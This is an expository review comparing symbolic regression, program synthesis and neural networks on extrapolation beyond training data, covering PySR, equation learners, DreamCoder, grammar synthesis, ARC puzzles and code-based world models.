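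A small grammar defines the search space. An expression is a variable, a constant, or an operator applied to smaller expressions, and the operators might include +, −, ×, ÷, exp, log, sin and cos. Every expression is therefore a tree, with operators at the inner nodes and variables or constants at the end nodes. The tree for x × x has three nodes, and the tree for x × x + 0.01 × x has seven.

Most systems search by testing candidate equations and modifying them. The widely used PySR keeps a population of trees, favours those with low error, and makes new trees by exchanging branches between them. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) also describes exhaustive search and search with a neural network, which are used in other program synthesis too. If a candidate contains unknown constants, as in c₀ · x₁ · exp(−c₁ · x₂), a numerical routine finds the values that fit the data best,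 so the search only has to find the equation's form.

The system then scores each candidate by

average error on the data + λ · (size of the expression),

where λ is the price of each extra node. Suppose the data are noisy values of x², and x × x has an average squared error of 2,000 because of the noise. Adding 0.01 × x happens to lower the error to 1,999.75, at a cost of four nodes. If λ is 0.1, the extra nodes cost 0.4 and the system prefers x × x. If λ is 0.01, they cost only 0.04, so the system keeps a term that does not belong there. The score is a rough version of the preference for short programs.

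### Fitting a noisy quadratic

*No shortcuts to knowledge* compares symbolic regression with a neural network on 10,000 noisy samples of x², with x between −50 and 100. Outside that range, the network's predictions diverge from the true curve, while the learned equation stays close to it. The essay presents this as evidence in favour of programs.

However, the learned equation has extra terms that the true equation, x², lacks, so it extrapolates usefully without exact recovery. Whether such terms matter depends on how fast they grow. A leftover 0.01x adds only 10 at x = 1,000, where the right answer is 1,000,000. A leftover 0.00001x³ also adds only 10 at x = 100, which noise could easily hide, but it doubles the prediction at x = 100,000.

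### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains why the network fails. Its main results concern networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit's output eventually either stays positive or stays at zero. From then on, every unit's output changes at a constant rate, so the network's prediction follows a straight line.

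We can't tell from this argument how soon the straight line begins. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training data, and linear fits to them always had an R² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect line).

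Suppose a network matches x² perfectly up to x = 100 and then continues with the slope it has there, which is 200. At x = 1,000 it predicts

10,000 + 200 × 900 = 190,000,

but the right answer is 1,000,000. The gap at any x above 100 is (x − 100)², so at x = 110 it is only 100, less than 1 per cent of the true value. A real network may settle on a somewhat different slope, but no constant slope can follow a parabola for long.

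Extrapolating in straight lines can work if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same idealised conditions, a ReLU network matches a linear target function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With two input variables, four examples are enough if there is one on each side of the origin along each axis. Linear regression would need only two, but a ReLU network can have different slopes on the two sides, so it needs examples from both. When the training data held one input constant, or included only negative values of some inputs, the networks extrapolated much worse. So a neural network can compute the same function as the true model if the target is suitable and the data are varied enough.

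### Networks with the right operation built in

Xu and colleagues also replaced the ReLUs with other units. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well. Four-layer networks of these units did not, because squaring three times produces powers up to the eighth. Networks of tanh units, which apply an S-shaped curve to their input, could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions.

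The same idea works for more complicated tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance d to each junction u by the rule

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network has a similar form, since each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. If the designer makes it combine them by taking the minimum, the trainable parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. If it takes a sum instead, as such networks usually do, the trainable parts have to learn a non-linear function and will continue it wrongly outside the training range. Xu and colleagues found that the version with the minimum had much lower errors on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and road lengths. The choice mattered less within the training range.

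The designer can also put the non-linear step into the inputs. For objects moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network each neighbour's mass multiplied by the displacement towards it and divided by the cube of the distance. This input added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it left only linear steps to learn. The network then predicted motion better for masses and distances unlike those in training.

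These results suggest that the important difference in the quadratic example is whether the function class matches the target function, and both programs and networks can have matched or unmatched classes. A network of squaring units can extrapolate x². A symbolic regression system with only the operators + and − can only build straight lines, so it would do no better than a ReLU network.

Symbolic regression still has a practical advantage. The designer of the squaring network had to know that the answer was quadratic, while PySR can search over quadratics, exponentials, sine waves and combinations of them. Xu and colleagues write that finding the right non-linearity often requires "domain expertise or model search", and symbolic regression is one way to do that search.

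### Equation-learning networks

*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the Equation Learner (EQL), a neural network that learns which operations to use. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them to units with different functions. Some units leave a sum unchanged or take its sine or cosine, while others multiply two sums. A multiplication unit outputs x² when the weights make both of its sums equal to x. Gradient descent trains the weights, and a penalty pushes unnecessary ones towards zero so that someone can read a formula from the remaining connections. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (Sahoo et al., 2018) added division.

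An EQL network is both a neural network and a search over equations. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) shows an example from Sahoo and colleagues in which the network found the correct equation and could extrapolate perfectly.

*Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) compares an EQL network with an ordinary one on a problem from string theory. The networks predict the natural logarithm of the number of ways to divide certain geometric objects into simple pieces, a number that grows rapidly with a quantity called h¹¹. Beyond its training range, the ordinary network had an average error of 5.9 per cent at h¹¹ = 12 and 6.6 per cent at 13. Its average prediction at 13 was 10.75 instead of 11.76, which makes the typical count too low by a factor of about 2.7. The paper reports that the EQL network extrapolated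 significantly better. The counts come from geometry and not from a known equation, so this success is not evidence that the network found a true formula.

*Complex Equation Learner* (2026), which presents a later method of this kind, treats low extrapolation error as a "practical proxy" for finding the true equation. However, an example from Kahlmeyer and colleagues shows that a learner can extrapolate well in one direction without having found the true equation. The formulas x² and x² + log x are almost indistinguishable for large x. At x = 1,000 the logarithm adds only about 7 to 1,000,000, so a learner that missed it would pass a test there. At x = 0.001, the same learner would predict a millionth, when the true value is about −7.

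### A formula from the wrong family

A formula can also be compact and accurate on its training data but fail badly elsewhere. Suppose a drink at 90 °C cools in a room at 20 °C. Newton's law of cooling gives its temperature after t minutes as

T = 20 + 70 · e^(−s), where s = t/35.

Someone who measures the drink for 35 minutes might describe it with a fifth-degree polynomial instead:

T = 20 + 70 · (1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6 + s⁴/24 − s⁵/120).

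The polynomial stays within 0.09 °C of the true temperature during those 35 minutes. After 175 minutes the drink is at 20.5 °C, but the polynomial gives −843 °C, far below absolute zero. A straight line that continued the curve from the 35-minute mark, as a ReLU network might, would give −57 °C, which is also absurd but much closer to the true temperature.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues show the same failure with a polynomial fitted to cooling data. They chose its degree with a standard criterion that penalises extra coefficients, but the polynomial still fell below room temperature soon after the data ended. The penalty could not prevent this because all the candidates were polynomials, and every non-constant polynomial eventually rises or falls without limit. PySR's equation extrapolated better.

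### How often systems find the true equation

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that use large language models to propose equations. Because language models can reproduce memorised textbook formulas without using the data, the benchmark avoids familiar ones. It has 111 physics equations rearranged to solve for a different variable, and 128 new equations that combine known scientific terms with invented ones.

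The highest score on the rearranged equations was 31.5 per cent. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1 per cent as the best result on the new equations, but their detailed results show that this figure is for materials science alone. The best scores in the other subjects were 25.3 per cent in biology, 11.1 per cent in chemistry and 9.9 per cent in physics. Different systems achieved these scores. When each system's scores are weighted by the number of problems in each subject, the best single system found about 13 per cent of the new equations. All the systems used language models that are small or early by current standards, so systems with newer models may do better.

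These scores also depend on what counts as finding the equation. Shojaee and colleagues removed all the constants and used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether the remaining form matched the true one, so an equation with the right form but the wrong constants would pass, although it could extrapolate badly. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human judges in 94.6 per cent of 130 cases, but where only about 10 per cent of equations are correct, a 5.4 per cent rate of disagreement could change the score considerably.

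In their benchmark of 1,000 secret formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead accepted an equation if it differed from the true one only by a constant amount or a constant factor. PySR found 29 per cent of the formulas and an older system, gplearn, found 5 per cent, while three others found none. On a separate set of physics equations, PySR found nearly all of those with up to three operators but almost none with more than 13. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) ignores the form of the equation and requires its largest relative error to be at most 0.00001, both inside the training range and beyond it, with a looser limit for noisy data.

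A system that searches for equations can also depend on its own training distribution, as Li and Ellis found for language models that write programs. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested whether three systems that rely on pretrained neural networks could recover x² from samples. When they moved the samples away from the range used in pretraining, the systems found x² far less often, although the equation was the same.

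On simpler rules, symbolic regression can have a large advantage over a neural network. *TabularMath* (2026) turns school word problems into tables of quantities and answers. The learners train on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and must predict higher ones. PySR solved 72 of 100 problems, while TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables, solved two. PySR saw only the main quantities in each problem, which may have made its task easier. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.5 per cent when those quantities stayed within their training ranges to 69.8 per cent when they did not.

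The kind of rule mattered greatly here too. For every problem with a linear, multiplicative, quadratic or rational rule, at least one formula-fitting method gave exact answers. Of the 49 problems with other kinds of rule, 23 were not solved by any of these methods.

### Accurate extrapolation without the true equation

Shojaee and colleagues found that systems with higher symbolic accuracy on the new equations also tended to extrapolate better. We would expect this if finding the true equation improves extrapolation, but the comparison uses averages for whole systems, and a better search could improve both scores without one causing the other. On 88 per cent of the materials science problems, all of one system's predictions were within 10 per cent of the truth, although it found the right form of equation on only 4 per cent.

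*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) measured recovery and extrapolation separately on 109 of the new equations. In its system, a language model proposes about 1,000 candidate forms for each problem, and a numerical routine fits the constants. The language model is also given a summary of how earlier candidates went wrong. The table shows the median error of this system and three others, as a percentage of the standard deviation of the correct answers. The percentages are the square roots of the published squared errors. LLM-SR is an earlier system that uses a language model, and Ensemble-SINDy adds up terms from a fixed library.

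| System | Error inside the training range | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 14% | 166% |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 0.06% | 25% |
| LLM-SR | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Cham and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Ensemble-SINDy was more accurate than LLM-SR inside the training range but five times worse beyond it. So even among systems that learn equations, a good fit to the training data did not reliably predict good extrapolation.

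Cham and colleagues' system recovered the true function in only 12 of the 104 problems where they could check. But its median extrapolation error was 0.8 per cent, so its error was no higher than that on at least 55 of the 109 problems. Even if it recovered the true function in all five unchecked problems, it must have extrapolated to within 0.8 per cent on at least 38 problems without recovering the true function. This is strong evidence that accurate extrapolation does not require recovery, at least over the distances that the benchmark tests.

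The effect of the summaries supports the same conclusion. With them, the system recovered 12 functions rather than eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Its median squared error beyond the training range also fell by a factor of 40, which could not be chance. The summaries apparently helped the system find better approximations much more often than they helped it find the true equation.

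Approximations can still fail outside the training range when their fit to the training data gives no sign of it. In one problem about population growth, the leading candidates agreed almost perfectly on the training data. When the inputs went beyond the training range by a quarter of its width, the squared difference between two candidates' predictions rose to about a third of the variance. At most one of the two could be right there, and their fit didn't show which.

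Cham and colleagues use this disagreement as a warning. Their system keeps up to 24 candidates and widens its error bars wherever the candidates' predictions diverge. The error bars were meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Beyond the training range, the adjustable bars contained it at least 88 per cent of the time on 100 of the 109 problems, while bars of fixed width did so on 58. The method can work without the true equation among the candidates, but the candidates must make different mistakes. If they all share the same wrong term, their predictions will be wrong in the same way and the error bars will stay narrow.

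## Programs and simulators inferred from examples

Symbolic regression finds formulas that apply a fixed number of operations to a fixed number of inputs. Many other tasks have inputs of varying size, such as lists, sentences and grids. Programs for these tasks need to repeat steps, which they can do with loops or recursion (a program running itself on a smaller input).

### Correct at every length

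A recursive program for doubling every number in a list needs two instructions:

- If the list is empty, return an empty list.
- Otherwise, double the first number and put it in front of the result of running this program on the rest of the list.

Two checks prove that this works for lists of every length. The first instruction is right for the empty list. And if the program is right for lists of length n, it is also right for lists of length n + 1, because it doubles the first number and then correctly handles the remaining list of length n. So it is right for length 1, then for length 2, and so on.

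This proof works only if the program is correct. Suppose a synthesiser has to find a program from three examples:

[9] → 9, [5, 4] → 5, [3, 1, 2] → 3.

The intended program returns the largest number, but "return the first number" also fits the first three examples and is shorter. A fourth example, [2, 7] → 7, rules it out. But "return the larger of the first and last numbers" fits all four examples and gives 4 instead of 8 for the list [1, 8, 4]. This program also runs on lists of any length, but it is wrong more often on longer ones. In a shuffled list of 100 different numbers, the largest is at one of the ends only 2 per cent of the time.

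Li and Ellis measured how often a real system makes this kind of mistake. For each text-editing problem, their system used a language model to write many programs, discarded those that failed any of the examples, and picked one of the rest at random. At least one program also passed the held-out tests on 88 per cent of the problems, but the program the system picked passed them on only 82 per cent. So on about 6 per cent of problems, the system picked a program that merely fitted the examples when a better one was available. Some problems had very few held-out tests, so the 88 and 82 per cent figures may both be too high.

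More examples help if they are varied. When Nye and colleagues gave their system only a few phrases from an artificial language, several grammars often fitted all of them, and some of those grammars failed on new phrases. With 50 or more phrases, the chance of failure fell below 1 per cent.

### How DreamCoder extends its own language

Even with enough examples, a synthesiser still has to find the program. If it can choose among b operations at each of d steps, there are roughly b^d candidates. With ten operations and 32 steps, that is 10^32. A larger language can make the search much easier. With 30 operations, some of which each replace many basic ones, the same task might take five steps, leaving 30^5, or about 24 million, candidates.

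Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that builds such a language for itself. It starts with a few operations and a set of training tasks, each with its own examples, and then repeats a cycle of three phases:

- Search: the system tries programs for each task in an order that a neural network suggests after processing the examples. It keeps up to five programs that fit.
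- Library growth: it rewrites these programs to expose the fragments they share, and adds the most useful fragments to the language as new operations.
- Training on generated tasks: it assembles random programs from the enlarged library and runs them to create new problems. It solves those problems and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the network's training data comes from these problems and half from real tasks that the system has already solved.

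Suppose the search has found one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Written in basic operations, both programs contain the same instructions for working through a list. DreamCoder rewrites both programs to separate those instructions from the arithmetic, and the shared part becomes a new operation, which programmers call "map", that applies any function to every item. DreamCoder applies the minimum description length principle to many tasks at once, adding a fragment to its library only if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the programs written with it.

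DreamCoder then builds new library operations from earlier ones. In the list-processing experiment, it learned an operation that filters a list, used it to define one that finds the largest number, and used that to define one that finds the nth largest. It sorted lists by using this last operation to collect the largest number, the second largest, and so on. The sorting program makes five calls to the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

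DreamCoder learned text editing from 128 automatically generated tasks. With ten minutes for each problem, it solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards.

The starting language can already contain part of the true model. For lists and text, Ellis and colleagues supplied "map", which applies an operation to every item in a list, and "fold", which combines all the items into one result, such as their sum. These two operations make it possible to write a short program that works on lists of any length. In a separate experiment, they supplied only a small set of operations from the 1959 language Lisp, a general form of recursion, and 20 introductory programming tasks. DreamCoder solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors, and reinvented fold, map and an operation that measures the length of a list. Designers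 therefore don't have to supply the standard list operations, but here they did supply recursion and a set of tasks whose solutions share those patterns.

DreamCoder found 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities after building vector operations out of arithmetic, map and fold. This is impressive because it wasn't given any vector operations. But the data for each law contained only the quantities in that law, so the system didn't have to work out what to measure. Ellis and colleagues also expressed physical constants in Planck units, in which the gravitational constant equals 1, so DreamCoder didn't have to estimate that number either.

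### A program for handwriting

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built much more of the true process into their model. It represents a written character as a short program for moving a pen. The program sets how many strokes there are, which small movements make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones. Running it produces a drawing, with random variation in the strokes and in the character's overall shape and position. If ψ is the program, θ the details of one drawing and I the resulting image, then

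P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ).

Given an image of a new character, the model searches for programs that probably produced it. It then compares other images with the first by calculating how likely the same programs are to produce them.

Lake and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 30 alphabets in Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, and tested the model on alphabets not used in training. The task was to match one image of a character to the same character among 20 that someone else had drawn from the same alphabet. The model's error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people, 8.0 per cent for a neural network designed for the task and 13.5 per cent for a standard convolutional network. With five training alphabets, the model's error rate rose to about 4 per cent and the convolutional network's to between 22 and 24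 per cent.

This experiment comes close to directly testing whether programs generalise because they match the true process. Lake and colleagues also tried a version of the model that drew every character as a single stroke. It was still a probabilistic program for moving a pen, but people lift the pen when they write many characters. The single-stroke version's error rate was 14.0 per cent, about the same as the convolutional network's, so giving the program the wrong structure removed its whole advantage over that network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the single-stroke model was also less flexible and may have fitted many characters badly.

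Part of the gap may also come from the training data. The handwriting model learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, while the networks learned only from the images. The designers, who knew the characters were drawn with pens, built strokes into the model.

The model also reproduced the characters people draw better than the pen movements they use to draw them. When judges saw a set of characters drawn by people next to a set drawn by the model, they identified the model's set 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. When they watched films of the characters being drawn, they were right 59 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when Lake and colleagues randomised the order and direction of the model's strokes. Different pen movements can produce nearly identical images, just as different sorting algorithms can produce identical lists.

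Neural networks later improved on this benchmark, but comparisons were difficult. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, found notable progress in recognising characters from one example, though many researchers had made the task easier. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) explains that one common change was to choose the 20 characters from different alphabets, which made them easier to tell apart. Progress was slower on the other tasks, such as drawing new examples and dividing a character into strokes.

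### Learned rule systems

The artificial languages of Nye and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because their program synthesiser and a rival neural network, meta seq2seq, were trained on the same kind of problem. For each training problem, the researchers sampled a random grammar with three or four words for colours and two to four words that rearrange or repeat phrases, then generated 10 to 20 example phrases from it. The synthesiser learned to write the grammar, while meta seq2seq learned to translate new phrases directly.

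Nye and colleagues tested the synthesiser and meta seq2seq on a small language that other researchers had used to study human learners. The synthesiser translated 98.75 per cent of the new phrases correctly, more than the average person, and meta seq2seq translated 25 per cent correctly. A version of the synthesiser that output its most likely grammar without checking it against the examples translated 37.5 per cent correctly.

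The synthesiser also handled grammars with more rules than any it was trained on. It got 96.0 per cent of phrases right with seven rearranging words, instead of the usual two to four, and 77.5 per cent with 13. Meta seq2seq scored between 53 and 69 per cent over that range. A correct grammar would still work for phrases of any length, but the synthesiser found correct grammars less often as the languages became less like those in its training.

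The next test was SCAN, a set of about 21,000 simple English commands such as "jump around left", each paired with a sequence of actions. In one version, the learner trains on commands that need up to 22 actions and is tested on commands that need 24 to 48. An ordinary translation network from earlier work got 13.8 per cent of the longer commands right. The synthesiser got all of them right, along with everything in three other versions of the test, using less than 2 per cent of the training examples.

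However, the designers had changed their family of grammars so that it would include the SCAN grammar. Their first family could not express SCAN, because every word had to correspond to an action and phrases could be joined in only one way, so they removed both restrictions. At test time, they also chose example phrases that more closely resembled the synthesiser's training problems.

The perfect scores required a suitable language, a network that proposed good candidates, and a test that rejected bad ones. Nye and colleagues tried several other ways of searching the same family of grammars, including drawing from it at random, and these solved almost nothing even though the family contained the right grammar. Without the checking step, the trained network never scored more than 13.3 per cent. Meta seq2seq, trained on the same broad family of grammars, was right less than 1 per cent of the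 time.

In a final experiment, the system received the basic number words of a real language and 30 examples of longer numbers, and had to find rules for the rest. The designers based the family of grammars on English, Spanish and Chinese. The system was perfect on Japanese, Italian and Korean, which it had never seen, but scored 75.5 per cent on French and 69.5 per cent on Vietnamese. French uses "sixty-ten" for 70 and "four-twenties" for 80, while the family of grammars assumed counting in tens, so the true rules may have been hard or impossible to express. In such cases the system returns an approximation, the grammar that fits the most examples.

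### New kinds of problem

In most of these experiments, the synthesiser's test problems came from the same source as its training problems, or from a slightly harder version of it. Older methods that enumerate programs don't depend on training problems, although they are faster when the answer is short in the chosen language. A synthesiser guided by a neural network may also fail because a problem is unlike those it was trained on.

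Li and Ellis tested this with a seven-billion-parameter language model already trained on a lot of code. They wrote or collected a small set of problems, had a language model produce thousands of similar ones, and trained the model on those. It solved 76 per cent of the test problems when the original problems came from the same collection of spreadsheet edits as the test, and 59 per cent when they came from an easier collection. The model could write its programs in Python, a general-purpose language, so the correct program was always available and the difficulty was finding it.

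The model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which the system checked against the examples. On unfamiliar problems it wrote fewer good candidates, but usually some, so extra attempts could partly make up for the lack of relevant training. Li and Ellis adapted the model by running it on unfamiliar problems, adding the programs that worked to its training data, and repeating the process. This increased the number of solved problems by about 16 per cent for lists and text. It roughly tripled the number in a drawing task where the model had trained on programs of up to 12 lines and had to write longer ones. The adapted model still could not solve problems that resembled nothing it had already solved.

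In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) trained small Transformers from scratch, so that they knew exactly which problems were unfamiliar to the networks. They listed every arithmetic expression in one variable with up to six operations, such as sin(x) + x/x, and kept about seven million. For each problem, a network received 1,000 input–output pairs from an expression and had to write an expression that gave the same outputs.

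Voigt and colleagues measured both the behavioural distance between two expressions, which compares the shapes of their graphs, and the structural distance, which compares their trees of operations. For each distance, they trained on expressions from the 80 per cent nearest the centre and tested on new expressions from that region and on expressions from outside it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

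| What was unfamiliar | Attempts | Inside the training region | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the graph | 1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Shape of the graph | 10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Structure of the expression | 1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Structure of the expression | 10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

Unfamiliar graphs did not lower the success rate, as long as the network could describe them with familiar combinations of operations. Unfamiliar structures lowered it by about 30 per cent, and the gap was wider in larger networks. Some of that drop may have occurred because unusual structures are harder to find even for a network trained on them, but the experiment had no such network for comparison. Voigt and colleagues also did not let the networks write out intermediate reasoning.

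The same experiments show that a change in frequencies alone can greatly reduce the success rate. A network whose training set emphasised variety in the graphs solved 30.5 per cent of similar test problems, but about 10 per cent when the test sampled the same seven million expressions differently. The bound on errors under frequency shifts is weak here, because a network that fails on 69.5 per cent of problems could fail on all of them if the difficult ones became only 1.44 times as common. A network trained on a sample with variety in both graphs and structures had a lower best success rate, but it solved about 19 per cent of problems on all three test sets.

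### Search and pretraining on grid puzzles

The best-known test of this kind of generalisation is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared program synthesis with neural networks on simple puzzles of this type.

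All the systems learned from 14 tasks, such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one column, or colouring every shape green. The seven test tasks combined these operations in new ways, for example by flipping a grid horizontally, shifting it to the right and then flipping it vertically. Each system had three minutes per puzzle.

Ouellette's program synthesiser, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. After each instruction it runs the program so far, and a neural network uses the resulting grid to suggest the next instruction. The main competitor was a language model that predicts the output grid directly, after brief extra training on the examples in each test puzzle. Ouellette ran the experiment first with this model trained from scratch, and then with its original pretraining on text and code.

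| System | Median success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Older synthesiser without intermediate grids | 43% |
| GridCoder 2's network without search | 10% |
| Language model from scratch, with extra training on each puzzle | 10% |
| The same, with flipped and rotated training grids | 36% |
| Pretrained language model, flipped and rotated grids, no extra training on each puzzle | 50% |
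| The same, with extra training on each puzzle | 90% |

Among systems with comparable training data, program search did best by a wide margin. The pretrained language model did better still, and Ouellette argues this was because the tasks were no longer new to it. Its pretraining probably included code that flips or shifts a table of numbers. The flipped and rotated grids had a similar effect. No training task shifted a grid to the left, but rotating a right-shift puzzle by 180 degrees produces a left shift, and with these grids success on the left-shift task rose from zero to 90 per cent.

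This explanation is plausible, but it applies to the program synthesiser too, because its designer gave it a domain-specific language in which every test task has a short solution. The synthesiser got relevant knowledge from this language and the other system got it from pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that either could succeed without such knowledge.

The DSL also limited GridCoder 2 on real puzzles. Even a slightly larger DSL could express only 18 of the training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC, mainly because the DSL could not pick out an object in a grid. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of those 18, which is 1.5 per cent of the whole training set.

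GridCoder 2 sometimes succeeded with a program other than the intended one. One task was to flip a grid and shift it one column to the right, which should leave the leftmost column black. In the example grid that column contained nothing to erase, and GridCoder 2's program left out the instruction that blanks it. Ouellette describes this as a more efficient solution, but it would fail on a grid with colours in that column, so it is a shortcut that does not recover the rule.

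For several years, many researchers saw ARC as a case where neural networks would need explicit program search. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* gives the usual reason, that a search over programs can ignore output grids that no short transformation would produce. François Chollet, who created ARC, and Mike Knoop argued for program search in 2024. When Ouellette wrote in 2025, no leading system had exceeded 29 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which he called evidence of "a fundamental missing functionality". By 2026, reported scores for large neural models had exceeded 90 per cent.

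Those scores refute the prediction that success on ARC would require a search through a hand-designed language. They are weaker evidence about how the models succeed. A puzzle asks for only one or two output grids, so a model can get it right with a rule that would fail on other grids, as GridCoder 2 did. The scores also don't show how similar the puzzles were to the models' training data.

### Reasoning and writing code at test time

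Large models now commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this weakens the argument from loops. A Transformer runs a fixed number of layers for each symbol it writes, so it can't carry out a loop of unlimited length while producing one symbol. But if it writes down each intermediate result, it can repeat the same small step as often as the input requires. To add up a long list, for example, it can write a running total after each number. Every step then looks like an ordinary addition, even if the list is longer than any in the training data.

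A program still has the advantage of exact execution. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.999^1000). A computer running a correct program makes practically no such mistakes. A model can get the same reliability by writing the program and having a computer run it, as Li and Ellis's model did. If the code is right, the model's answers then generalise to inputs of any size, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether the network or the program is responsible for the generalisation.

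The experiments also suggest that programs succeed partly because a computer can search through candidates and check them, which has little to do with recovering the true model. Removing the search and checking from Nye and colleagues' synthesiser reduced its SCAN scores from 100 per cent to between 0 and 13 per cent, and removing the search from GridCoder 2 reduced its score from 80 to 10 per cent. In each case, the same network was still writing programs. Li and Ellis suggest that a language model's tendency to produce many strange candidates even becomes useful when a computer can reject the wrong ones.

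A program is easy to check against the examples because one piece of code has to reproduce all of them. A network that translates each new phrase separately gives no single rule to test, as Nye and colleagues point out. Checking brings a learner closer to the true function wherever the examples are informative. But it tests only agreement with the examples, so a program that omits a step they don't require passes as easily as the intended one.

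### World models written as code

A synthesiser can also write a simulator. A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions, and in code it can be a function f that takes the current state s and an action a and returns the next state. The agent first records what happens when it acts. A language model then proposes code for f, and a computer checks whether

f(s_t, a_t) = s_(t+1)

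for every recorded step t. If the code gets some steps wrong, the language model receives those steps along with the code and tries to repair it. The cycle continues until the code reproduces all the records or the time runs out. The agent can then plan by trying out sequences of actions in the simulator before it acts. This is the check that Nye and colleagues used, with states and actions in place of phrases.

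Such a check can miss errors in a simulator of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Suppose the records contain boxes moving into empty squares and boxes stopping against walls. The code might then include the rule "a pushed box moves unless the next square is a wall". This rule reproduces every record, and because it does not depend on position or warehouse size, it transfers to many new levels. But if the player pushes one box against another in a new level, the simulator will move the first box into the second box's square, whereas in the real game neither box moves.

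A language model might well include the missing condition anyway, since it has probably read descriptions of Sokoban. The simulator would then be correct, but because of pretraining rather than the recorded steps. Experimenters need games with unfamiliar rules to find out what a system can learn from the records alone.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent of this kind in *WorldCoder* and tested it on grid games, including Sokoban. The agent's code must reproduce the records and also imply that some plan will earn a reward. If the plan fails when the agent tries it, the failure becomes a new record that the code must reproduce. This leads the agent to look for situations its records leave out. It learned from far fewer actions than standard neural methods, and when it moved to a related environment, it could edit its existing code instead of starting again.

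One long program is awkward to repair, and it suits environments with chance events badly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use many small programs instead, each of which describes one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. Every program gives a probability for the next state, and the system multiplies them:

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s, a)^(wᵢ).

The weights wᵢ come from the data, so a program that predicts badly can have little influence. The system learned models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a short record of play, and an agent used them to plan in levels it hadn't seen. Using separate programs for separate mechanisms also brings the learned model's structure closer to the true model's, since a change to one mechanism may require only one new program. But the division into programs is guaranteed to match the game's real mechanisms only if the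 records show those mechanisms varying separately.

Lehrach and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model a game's written rules and records of play. The model turned these into a simulator, which a standard search algorithm used to choose moves. They tested this method on ten games, including four they had invented so that the games could not be in the model's training data. The resulting player did as well as or better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games.

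This shows that code can be a good way to use knowledge of the rules, including new rules. It is weaker evidence about discovering rules, because the written description already contained most of what the simulator needed. Some of the advantage also comes from the search algorithm, which can examine many possible continuations before each move. In games with hidden cards, the simulator is also harder to check, because two simulators can deal the hidden cards differently and still match everything the players saw.

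## Programmatic and neural control policies on unfamiliar tasks

An agent can also act without a simulator by following a policy, either a program or a neural network. In several experiments between 2018 and 2021, programmatic policies kept working on unfamiliar race tracks, parking spaces and mazes where neural policies failed. The neural policies came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward.

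### A racing program with two feedback controllers

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the driver reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. They searched only for programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller, a standard engineering tool, keeps a reading near a target by adding three corrections, which depend on the current gap between the two (proportional), the sum of recent gaps (integral) and the latest change in the reading (derivative).

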